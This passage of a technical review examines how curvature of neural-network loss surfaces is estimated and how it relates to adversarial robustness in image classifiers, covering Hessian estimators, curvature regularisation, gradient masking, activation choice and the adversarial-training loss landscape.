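where $H$ is the Hessian at $t$. The slope raises one of the outer values as much as it lowers the other, so it cancels. Curvature changes the numerator by $a^2\, v^\top H v$, hence the division by $a^2$. Dividing by $a$ instead would make the answer a hundred times too small at $a = 0.01$, and scores computed with different values of $a$ would not be comparable.

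The step must not be too small either. In single-precision arithmetic, a loss near 1 has a rounding error of about $10^{-7}$. This causes an error in the curvature of about 0.1 at $a = 0.001$ and about 10 at $a = 0.0001$. A large step avoids this problem but averages the curvature over a stretch of the line.

With a suitable step, the absolute value of the result is a lower bound on the spectral norm. The curvature along $v$ is an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and its eigenvector. For the example matrix, the curvature is 0 along $(1, 0)$ and $-3$ along $(0, 1)$, while the norm is 4. The estimate equals the norm only if $v$ is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. In high dimension, a random direction is nearly useless for estimating the norm. If an input Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 zeros, the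 expected curvature along a random direction is about 0.003.

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for the direction of largest curvature. They start from several probe directions, improve them by gradient ascent and keep the largest value they find. Their measure applies to weights and scales each step by the weight's size. In their comparisons of trained models, the length of the step usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue.

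Kalra and colleagues use the direction of the update, which training already computes. They find the smallest step size $\eta_c$ at which the update would raise the loss, first by doubling or halving a guess and then by bisection, and report $2/\eta_c$. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. They applied it to language models with up to seven billion parameters, whereas most earlier curvature studies used models with around ten million.

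For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, $2/\eta_c$ is the curvature along the gradient, so it can't exceed the top eigenvalue. When Kalra and colleagues trained small networks on the full training set, the top eigenvalue rose steadily from early on, while $2/\eta_c$ stayed almost flat and then jumped to the stability limit.

### Random probes for the trace and the Frobenius norm

Random directions are poor at finding the largest eigenvalue but good at estimating sums over all of them. Hutchinson's method draws a vector whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and computes $v^\top H v$. On average the off-diagonal entries cancel, and what remains is the trace. The squared length of $Hv$ averages to the squared Frobenius norm:

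$$\mathbb{E}[v^\top H v] = \mathrm{tr}(H), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2.$$

The example matrix needs only two probes, because reversing the sign of $v$ changes neither estimate. The probe $(1, 1)$ gives $v^\top H v = 1$ and $\|Hv\|^2 = 5$, and the probe $(1, -1)$ gives $-7$ and $29$. The averages, $-3$ and $17$, are exactly the trace and the squared Frobenius norm, but estimates from a single probe can be far off. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of probes, so halving it takes four times as many probes.

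The average rise in loss under random noise also gives the trace, without any derivatives. Cheng and colleagues divide this rise by the square of the noise size, which gives half the trace, so their figure must be doubled to be comparable with Hutchinson's estimate.

Whether these sums can replace the spectral norm depends on the Hessian. Yao and colleagues proved in 2018 that, at almost any input, the input Hessian of a ReLU network has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are classes. With ten classes and no negative eigenvalues, the trace is between one and ten times the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm is at most 3.2 times as large. Either is a reasonable rough substitute in that case, though it can still rank images with similar spectral norms in a different order.

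The trace is not a reliable measure of sharpness for the parameter Hessian, which can have millions of nonzero eigenvalues of both signs. At the end of training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues added up to almost as much as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449 on their scale). These nearly cancel in the trace, so it is small even though the loss is not flat.

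Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) avoid this cancellation in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* by squaring the diagonal entries of the Hessian before summing them. Their measure ignores the off-diagonal entries, so a matrix with rows $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$ scores zero even though its eigenvalues are 2 and $-2$. The Frobenius norm includes every entry and needs only the same Hessian-vector products.

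### One example or the average

Even without opposite curvatures to cancel, the average Hessian can be much flatter than the Hessians that go into it. For $n$ examples with Hessians $H_1, \dots, H_n$,

$$\left\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n H_i \right\|_2 \le \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \|H_i\|_2,$$

because the curvature of the average along any direction is the average of the separate curvatures, and none of these exceeds its own example's norm. The two sides are equal only if all the examples have their largest curvature along a common direction and with the same sign.

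Suppose instead that each of the $n$ examples has a Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$, and that the corresponding eigenvectors are all perpendicular to each other. The average Hessian then has $n$ eigenvalues of $\lambda/n$. With 50,000 examples and $\lambda = 100$, the per-example norms average 100, but the norm of the average Hessian is only 0.002.

In real networks, the Hessian for a single example also differs from the average over many. In 2018, Yao and colleagues computed parameter Hessians from one training image, from 320, and from all 50,000. The 20 leading eigenvalues for the full set were positive, but the Hessian for a single image also had substantial negative eigenvalues.

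The top Hessian eigenvalue of a batch falls, on average, between that of a single example and that of the full set. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that, at fixed weights, the average top eigenvalue of batches of size $b$ exceeds that of the full set by an amount proportional to $1/b$. In the example with perpendicular directions, the excess is $\lambda/b - \lambda/n$. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that the full-set Hessian alone can therefore be misleading about the stability of small-batch training.

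Each example's score requires a separate calculation, but in input space these calculations are easy to run in parallel because the loss on one image doesn't depend on the pixels of another. A program can give each image its own vector, add up the losses, and get every image's Hessian-vector product from the same two backward passes. It must then rescale each vector separately.

In parameter space, all the examples share the same weights, so the same trick would return one Hessian-vector product for the summed loss rather than one for each image. A simple program therefore has to process the images one at a time. Ten power steps for each of 50,000 images take roughly as much arithmetic as ten to twenty ordinary passes through the data, but they run much more slowly because graphics processors are efficient only on large batches.

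### ReLU networks and batch normalisation

For a ReLU network, the input Hessian at a point leaves out all the bending that happens at the boundaries between linear pieces. In their 2018 proof, Yao and colleagues show what remains. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the class scores with respect to the image, and let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities. At almost any input,

$$H = J^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J.$$

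The middle factor is the multi-class confidence term. The formula requires no second derivative of the network. With ten classes, ten backward passes give $J$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ are then those of a ten-by-ten matrix, so one can compute the norm exactly without power iteration.

With two classes and $p$ now the probability of the correct label, the formula reduces to

$$\|H\|_2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\|g\|^2.$$

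The predicted probability and the size of the loss gradient $g$ therefore fully determine the norm at a point. This weakens the fragility claim, at least for such networks. If two models differ in the norm of their input Hessian at an image, they must also differ in the size of their loss gradient or in their confidence, and either difference could explain why one is easier to attack.

Finite differences can detect the missing bends, but the estimate depends on the step size. For example, the function $\max(0, s)$ has zero curvature at $s = -0.005$. A step of 0.001 gives zero there, while a step of 0.01 crosses the bend at $s = 0$ and gives 50.

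In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch. The loss on one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, so the image has no Hessian of its own. Evaluation mode removes this dependence by using stored averages. Granziol's code switches to evaluation mode before measuring, while Ghorbani and colleagues define their loss batch by batch.

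The choice of statistics also affects training. Ghorbani and colleagues trained one ResNet-32 with batch statistics and another with statistics from the full training set. The second network learned much more slowly and had a few eigenvalues far above the rest. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both networks, so it would not have revealed the difference on its own.

Removing batch normalisation layers has no consistent effect on curvature. In *PyHessian*, Yao and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of a 20-layer ResNet was about 100 without batch normalisation and 150 with it. In a 32-layer ResNet, removing it raised the Hessian's trace from about 2,000 to 10,000, but accuracy also fell from 92 to 67 percent, so the two networks were hardly comparable.

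The same two groups disagree about residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that removing them slightly increased curvature, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing them shrank all the eigenvalues of a ResNet-32. Differences in training could explain the disagreement.

Random variation between batches is easier to control. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* draws its measurement batches once and reuses them for every model.

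## Experiments that lower curvature around the input

If large curvature makes a model fragile, a model trained to have less of it should be harder to attack. Researchers have tested this by penalising curvature, choosing activation functions with less curvature, and changing the loss. Most measured the input Hessian at individual test images and averaged the results.

### Curvature regularisation

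Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first examined how adversarial training changes the input Hessian. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 20 more epochs (passes through the data). Fine-tuning the same network, instead of training a second from scratch, kept other differences small. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian at 100 random test images. The original network had a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones.

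With a perturbation budget of 4, fine-tuning raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.2 to 56.9 percent. Under the one-step attack, accuracy rose from 38.0 to 61.0 percent, so the gap between the two attacks nearly closed. A small gap would be expected with low curvature, because when the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points towards the worst image and further steps add little.

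Adversarial training might still lower curvature only as a side effect of whatever makes it work. To find out, the researchers penalised curvature directly, in a method they called CURE. They started from the squared Frobenius norm, which random probes can estimate. But because only a few eigenvalues are large, most random directions reveal little. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1, which tends to be strongly curved. The penalty is

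$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x + hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. So CURE doesn't penalise the spectral norm itself, only the change in the gradient along one well-chosen direction. It takes two backward passes per update, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with 20-step PGD and a budget of 8.

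| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

CURE reached 83 percent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90 percent on the larger one, without training on attacked images. During fine-tuning, the estimated Frobenius norm fell as robust accuracy rose, and the final eigenvalues were similar to those after adversarial fine-tuning. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a cause of the robustness and not a by-product. They suggested that the remaining gap with adversarial training comes from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

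### Gradient masking

Results like these depend on the attack used to measure accuracy. A defence masks gradients if it keeps a gradient attack from finding errors that still exist within the budget, by making the loss uninformative. The measured accuracy is then too high. The loss can be so jagged that the gradient at the image points the wrong way, or so flat that the gradient is almost zero. A curvature penalty should make the loss less jagged, but it can also make it too flat for the attack to work.

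Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the jagged kind. For each image they searched the whole perturbation budget for the point where the loss differs most from its linear approximation:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \right|.$$

Adversarial training with only one or two PGD steps gave a $\gamma$ of around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps. Training against a weak attack thus produced a contorted loss that defeats weak attacks, but a stronger attack can still find the errors.

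The flat kind follows from the confidence term. Suppose a two-class model gives an image a raw score of 10, and the score falls by 20 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. The model errs once the score drops below zero, at a distance of 0.5. But at the original image it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99995, so the loss gradient has a norm of only 0.0009 and the input Hessian has a spectral norm of only 0.018. With these values, the quadratic approximation puts the nearest error at a distance of 8.7.

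Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the model's decisions, so the nearest error is still at 0.5. The gradient norm rises to 0.54 and the Hessian norm to 0.79, and the quadratic approximation now puts the nearest error at 0.51. A penalty on the curvature of the loss can therefore fall simply because the network becomes more confident.

This happened to Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*. Their penalty bounds the largest rise in loss that the second-order approximation allows within the budget, so it includes both the gradient and the Hessian. When they computed it at the clean image, the networks became almost 100 percent confident and the penalty stopped having any effect. They then computed it at a point one PGD step away, where the network is less sure. The resulting ResNet-10 looked excellent under PGD on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8:

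| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Targeted attack on class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR (gradient and curvature) | 87.95 | 56.06 | 18.25 |
| Gradient penalty only | 65.84 | 32.28 | 27.56 |
| Adversarial training | 80.64 | 42.86 | 38.99 |

The last column comes from one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. This attack raises the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss, and high confidence does not flatten that difference. On this attack, SOAR went from first place to last. Two common checks had not revealed the problem. SOAR had held up well against attacks computed on other networks and against a search that uses only the predicted probabilities.

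Ma and colleagues considered masking, overfitting to cross-entropy attacks and a loose bound as possible explanations. They pointed out that the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack still left 36 percent accuracy, so masking could not account for all of the improvement. That seems right, since strong attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. But a defence should be judged by its accuracy under the most successful attack, which here is at most 18 percent.

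CURE did better on such checks. In the original tests on the WideResNet, raising PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4 to 41.1 percent. An attack that doesn't use gradients left accuracy at 44.5 percent, so it found fewer errors than PGD. It would usually find more if the loss were masked.

Qin and colleagues attacked the published CURE network with a stronger method that tries each wrong class in turn. The attack reduced its accuracy to 37.6 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for a published adversarially trained network. They also trained their own networks with both methods, using a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule. Adversarial training led CURE by 8.2 percentage points under a weak attack (56.8 to 48.6), but by only 3.4 under the strongest attack (48.8 to 45.4). CURE does make networks more robust, but less so than adversarial training.

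### Activation functions that bend less

A different way to lower curvature is to change the function that each unit of the network applies to its input. For a network with one hidden layer, weights $W_1$ and $w_2$, and activation function $\sigma$, the input Hessian of the raw score is

$$W_1^\top \, \mathrm{diag}\left(\sigma''(W_1 x) \odot w_2\right) W_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $\sigma''$ is small everywhere and the weights don't grow to compensate, the Hessian is small too.

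Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their activation function. They used 10-step PGD for training, and 20-step PGD with five restarts for testing. Functions with a larger maximum second derivative did produce larger top eigenvalues of the input Hessian on test images. Four of the functions gave these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

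| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Training images | Test images, end of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| ReLU | undefined (a kink) | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

Here the best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on images held out from training. Replacing ReLU with SiLU cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7 because the network did worse on the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images hardly changed.

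On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy at the end of training was 24.3 percent with SiLU and 18.8 percent with ReLU. The ReLU network did worse because of robust overfitting, in which robustness falls on new data while still rising on the training data. Stopping its training early gave 25.9 percent, about the same as the 25.8 percent of SiLU's best checkpoint. Low-curvature activations seem to prevent robust overfitting, but in these tests they did not make the best available model harder to attack.

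Singla and colleagues also found this effect with leaky ReLU, which is not smooth. It has a kink like ReLU but keeps a positive slope for negative inputs. They treated the difference between its two slopes as an approximate curvature, and robust overfitting again disappeared when that difference was small.

Yu and colleagues covered a much wider range in March 2026 and found that less curvature is not always better. They used three families of activation functions with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. One of them is

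$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}},$$

whose second derivative peaks at $\alpha/2$. Robust accuracy rose until the peak reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best setting gave 54.8 percent under AutoAttack with a budget of 8. ReLU gave 51.4 percent, GELU 51.7 and Swish, which is the same function as SiLU, 48.1. The researchers trained only one network per setting, so small differences may be noise. The same overall pattern appeared with two architectures, two datasets and three versions of adversarial training, however, which makes it unlikely that the whole curve is an accident.

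All the smooth functions in the 2021 table lie below this range, so the two studies hardly overlap. They seem to conflict on LiSHT, which has the most curvature of the smooth functions in that table and had the lowest test accuracy at the end of training. But LiSHT also differs from the others in more than its curvature, because it gives the same output for x and −x.

It is less clear why the middle of the range is best. Yu and colleagues suggest that too little bending limits what the network can represent, while too much makes the loss sharp. The first half of this explanation has a problem. Because $\sigma_\alpha(x) = \sigma_1(\alpha x)/\alpha$, replacing $\sigma_1$ with $\sigma_\alpha$ in a plain layered network has exactly the same effect as multiplying the weights before the activation by $\alpha$ and dividing the weights after it by $\alpha$. Networks with different values of $\alpha$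 can therefore represent the same functions. Changing $\alpha$ does change the scale at which training starts, and how the optimiser and any penalty on large weights act on the network. The best range of 4 to 10 may therefore depend on the choice of initial scale, optimiser and penalty.

The second half of the explanation uses the parameter Hessian rather than the input Hessian. Yu and colleagues built a measure from its diagonal entries, which was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. But they measured this on networks trained without attacks, while the robustness figures come from adversarially trained networks. The match is suggestive, but we can't tell from it how strongly the loss of the most robust networks curves around an image.

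### A bound on the adversarial loss

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, changed the training loss instead. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of raw class scores, and let $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ be the change that an attack causes. The Hessian of cross-entropy with respect to the scores never has a spectral norm above $\tfrac12$, so

$$\ell(f(x+\delta)) \le \ell(f(x)) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f \ell(f(x)) + \tfrac14 \|\Delta\|^2.$$

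They trained on the right-hand side of this inequality. The method was meant mainly for fast adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack and often produces networks that resist one-step attacks but not PGD.

You and Lee computed the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and averaged it for each training method. The new loss generally lowered this average. It also raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 4.3 points when added to six of nine existing training methods. For standard adversarial training with PGD, robust accuracy rose from 48.3 to 49.9 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 81.5 to 80.2 percent.

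Two methods showed almost no change, but FGSM-RS, which starts its one-step attack from a random point, got much worse. Its accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 43.3 to 38.5 percent, and its clean accuracy fell by 13 points. You and Lee think its attacked images are poor examples of what a real attacker would find, so the new loss smooths the wrong regions.

The lower eigenvalues are consistent with the idea that flatness protects a network, but they don't establish it. The new loss directly penalises any change an attack causes in the scores. That would make the network more robust even if curvature had no effect, and it would probably lower the curvature too.

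### Steadier explanations

Input curvature also affects explanations of a model's decisions. A common kind of explanation colours each pixel by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that pixel. Where curvature is high, a tiny change to the image can therefore produce a completely different explanation for the same prediction.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) lowered input curvature without a penalty term by training with a larger learning rate. Large steps keep the parameter Hessian's top eigenvalue low, because training is unstable otherwise. They proved that this effect carries over to the input Hessian when training is stable and close to convergence, and when a quantity that combines the sizes of weights, activations and their gradients does not fall as the learning rate grows.

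They then searched for small changes to an image that rotate the explanation while leaving the predicted probabilities nearly the same. Their score ranges from 0, for an explanation that doesn't rotate, to about 2, for one that reverses. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the larger learning rate lowered a ResNet-50's average score from 0.61 to 0.10 and a vision transformer's from 0.11 to 0.07. The scores varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

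Besides producing a flatter network, the larger learning rate raised accuracy on clean images, from 77 to 83 percent for the ResNet-50. The study also includes a baseline called explicit curvature regularisation, which, despite its name, penalises the size of the input gradient. It scored 0.11 on the ResNet-50, about the same as the larger learning rate, but training took about four times as long.

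A larger learning rate did not reliably make explanations steadier when they displayed a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next layer. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the softmax step, which forces the weights to sum to 1. An attacker can change an explanation without causing a classification error, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether curvature makes a classifier fragile.

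### Separating curvature from the gradient

Almost everything that lowers curvature also changes the gradient. In a two-class ReLU network at a fixed confidence, the norm of the input Hessian is proportional to the squared norm of the gradient, so halving the gradient cuts the curvature to a quarter. CURE has the same ambiguity because its penalty falls whether the gradient stays constant or shrinks everywhere.

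Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, ran the converse experiment and penalised only the gradient. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the linear approximation of the loss can rise by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The researchers added this sum, computed only on clean images, to the training loss. They trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet and measured its geometry on 3,200 validation images. AutoAttack had a budget of 4.

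| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient norm | Input Hessian spectral norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 28.7 | about $10^6$ | about $10^4$ |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 56.1 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

Normalised curvature is the Hessian spectral norm divided by the gradient norm, averaged over images. The gradient penalty contains no second derivatives, yet it lowered the Hessian spectral norm about a millionfold and recovered 92 percent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60 percent of the computation. A drop in curvature after an intervention is therefore weak evidence that lower curvature caused the robustness, since a smaller gradient could explain both.

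The adversarially trained model had slightly higher normalised curvature than the gradient-penalised one and a slightly lower raw spectral norm, but neither difference means much. The normalised values have a standard deviation of about 1.8 across images, so each average has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the 0.02 difference between the models. Although the two models have almost the same curvature at clean images, their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 4.5 points.

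The differences appear further from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between random points within the budget. The average squared error was less than half as large for the adversarially trained model as for the gradient-penalised one. Normalised curvature also rose more along the path of a PGD attack in the gradient-penalised model. The researchers suggest that this model overfits to clean images. This would be a familiar weakness of measuring at a single point, since a network can learn to be flat only where the penalty applies.

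The gradient penalty worked much better with a smooth activation function. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty and GELU activations reached 30.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 32.6 percent of adversarial training. With ReLU it reached only 6.8 percent, and its clean accuracy fell to 17 percent, so the ReLU network had not learned the task properly even without attacks. The researchers argue that gradient descent cannot reliably minimise the penalty when the gradient jumps, as it does in ReLU networks.

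By the definition of $\gamma$, no attack $\delta$ within the budget can change the loss by more than the linear term $|\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)|$ plus $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues trained networks with separate penalties on $\gamma$ and on the linear term at the point where the linear approximation is worst. A WideResNet trained this way reached 51.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, compared with 48.8 for adversarial training and 45.4 for CURE in the same setup. Penalising $\gamma$ alone also gave robust networks, although adding the linear term helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

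This is better evidence for a role of curvature than CURE provides, because $\gamma$ covers the whole perturbation budget and is zero for any linear loss, however steep. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of curvature from that of steepness. Qin and colleagues show that, under some approximations, a small $\gamma$ also limits the linear term for standard losses. Cross-entropy can't stay both steep and linear for long, because it flattens as the model becomes confident.

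Mustafa and colleagues have the cleanest design. Their penalty has one term for the gradient and another for the Hessian norm, so setting the second term's weight to zero gives a matching experiment without the curvature penalty. Both terms use the margin between two class scores, which contains no confidence term. They estimated the norm with ten steps of gradient ascent for each image and each wrong class. They tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, once on the cross-entropy loss and once on score differences, and kept the worse result.

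On handwritten digits, adding the curvature term made no clear difference up to a budget of 4.0 on Mustafa and colleagues' scale, but it helped at larger budgets. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, it beat the gradient term alone but did worse than adversarial training at budgets up to 4.0. They call their evaluation preliminary, and both datasets are much easier than CIFAR-10.

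A similar comparison in SOAR, on CIFAR-10, gave the opposite result. Adding second-order information to the gradient penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 24 points but lowered it by 9 points under the targeted attack on class scores. The two SOAR networks also differed by 22 points in clean accuracy, so they were not closely matched. A direct test of the fragility claim would need to hold the size of the gradient fixed in the trained networks, and neither comparison did this.

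## What adversarial training does to curvature in parameter space

Adversarial training makes a network robust by moving its weights to a different part of parameter space. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is flatter or sharper there, partly because some measure the loss on unchanged images and others measure the adversarial loss.

### Large batches and robust training

Yao and colleagues first used ordinary training. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with eight batch sizes, each time until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, and then attacked the networks in one step with a budget of 0.02. Clean test accuracy was between 77 and 79 percent for every batch size. The table gives results on training images for five of the eight.

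| Batch size | Top eigenvalue, parameter Hessian | Top eigenvalue, input Hessian | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 2.69 | 48.1 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 3.43 | 49.0 |
| 128 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 33.2 |
| 512 | 16.9 | 1.97 | 14.2 |
| 2,048 | 80.2 | 5.18 | 4.1 |

Robustness fell as the parameter eigenvalue rose, as it did on handwritten digits. The input eigenvalue didn't predict robustness, as with the other CIFAR-10 network. The network trained with batches of 512 was much easier to attack than the one trained with batches of 32, even though it had a smaller input eigenvalue and a slightly smaller input gradient.

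Yao and colleagues warn that the parameter Hessian has no general connection with robustness. For a model with one weight and the loss $(\theta x - y)^2$, the curvature is $2x^2$ in the weight and $2\theta^2$ in the image, so the curvature in the weight gives no information about the model's sensitivity to the image. Batch size could therefore affect sharpness and robustness separately. Yao and colleagues suggest that large batches make decision boundaries less stable.

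After ordinary training, they also trained networks on adversarial examples for a few more epochs. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs of one-step adversarial training raised average accuracy over five attacks from 17 to 63 percent. The leading eigenvalues of the parameter Hessian fell, whether the researchers computed it from one image, 320 images or the whole training set. They concluded that adversarial training favours flat regions. However, they seem to have computed these Hessians on clean images, so the result concerns a different loss from the one adversarial training minimises.

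### Why the adversarial loss has kinks

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* reaches the opposite conclusion for the adversarial loss $L_\epsilon$. Suppose that the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes by at most $a$ per unit of change in the weights, and by at most $b$ per unit of change in the image. Then, for any two weight settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

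$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta') - \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta)\| \le a\,\|\theta' - \theta\| + 2b\,\epsilon.$$

The first term is the usual bound for a smooth loss. The second appears because the worst-case image depends on the weights. When the weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the attacker may switch to a different image. Both images lie within $\epsilon$ of the original, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The second term doesn't shrink as $\theta'$ approaches $\theta$, so the gradient can jump.

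The paper illustrates the jump with the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$ at $x = 1$. With a budget of 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 if the weight $\theta$ is positive and 0.4 if it is negative. At $\theta = 0$ the slope is half the input, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the weight crosses zero. With a budget of 1.2, the slope jumps from $-0.1$ to 1.1. The loss then rises on both sides of zero, so the best weight is zero and the model ignores its input. The researchers prove that a large enough budget always has this effect on a linear classifier.

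Kinks also make it harder for training to converge. On a smooth loss, gradient descent with suitable steps brings the gradient to zero, but on a loss with kinks the theory guarantees only that the gradient falls to a size proportional to $\epsilon$. In the last 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradient was almost zero with ordinary training, while with adversarial training it was larger for larger budgets. Early in training, large budgets instead gave small gradients, and the networks were slow to leave their starting region.

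The researchers then estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the parameter Hessian at the end of training. Larger budgets consistently gave larger eigenvalues on CIFAR-10, with budgets up to 8, and on handwritten digits, with budgets up to 0.4 on a 0 to 1 scale.

To rule out a difference in the scale of the losses, they divided the eigenvalues by the average loss at random weights. This is a weak control because that average is nearly the same for every budget. A network with random weights gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about $\log 10 = 2.30$ (the measured averages on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.303 to 2.307). The division hardly changes the comparison, and it doesn't correct for confidence. An ordinary network ends training with very high confidence on its training images, which makes the confidence term tiny and the loss flat. A network trained with a large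 budget still makes uncertain predictions on many attacked images. This difference in confidence alone could account for part of the difference in eigenvalues.

Another experiment tested whether the worst-case images change when the weights do. The researchers shifted the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions and attacked both resulting networks. Along a random direction, the two attacks changed the images in nearly the same way, and robust accuracy stayed the same. Along the top eigenvector, the changes were much less alike, and robust error rose steeply. The attack therefore varies more along the sharpest direction, but a step in that direction also changes the network's behaviour more than a random step of equal length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the sharpness comes from the changing attack.

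If large budgets make the loss hard to minimise, raising the budget gradually from zero should help. For the ResNet-18, doing so lowered the error under the strongest attack tested from 57.3 to 55.7 percent without affecting clean accuracy. Some narrow networks for handwritten digits failed to train at a constant budget of 0.4 but trained well when the budget was raised gradually. Raising the learning rate gradually instead had no similar benefit. These gains fit the theory, but a small budget also produces easier examples, which could help for other reasons.

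### What a frozen image leaves out

Most measurements of the adversarial loss's Hessian run an attack, freeze the attacked images, and differentiate the loss on them twice with respect to the weights. For the gradient, freezing is harmless. By Danskin's theorem, if a single image is the worst case, the gradient of the adversarial loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that image. The second derivative has an additional term. If the worst-case image $x^*$ moves smoothly with the weights, the Hessian for one example is

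$$\nabla^2 L_\epsilon = \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,\ell(x^*, \theta) + \nabla^2_{\theta x}\,\ell(x^*, \theta)\,\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \theta}.$$

Holding the image fixed at $x^*$ keeps only the first term. The adversarial loss is never lower than the loss on any fixed image within the budget. If the attack has found the true worst case, the adversarial loss also equals the loss on $x^*$ at the current weights, so it curves upwards at least as much as the fixed-image loss in every direction. The top eigenvalue of the fixed-image Hessian is then a lower bound on that of the adversarial loss.

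In a linear model with the logistic loss and a Euclidean budget, we can calculate both terms. The attacker moves the image directly against the weight vector $w$. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label after the attack,

$$\nabla^2 L_\epsilon = q(1-q)\,x^* x^{*\top} + \frac{q\,\epsilon}{\|w\|}\left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\|w\|^2}\right).$$

Take the image $(1, 0)$ with a positive label, weights $(1, 0)$ and a budget of 0.5. The attack moves the image to $(0.5, 0)$, and $q$ is 0.38. The curvatures are:

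| Direction of the weight change | Clean loss | Frozen attacked image | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the weights | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| (0, 1), across the weights | 0 | 0 | 0.189 |

Calculating the Hessian with the attack held fixed gives a top eigenvalue of 0.059, less than a third of the true value. It also misses the direction in which the adversarial loss is sharpest. When the weights rotate, the attack rotates with them, which raises the loss.

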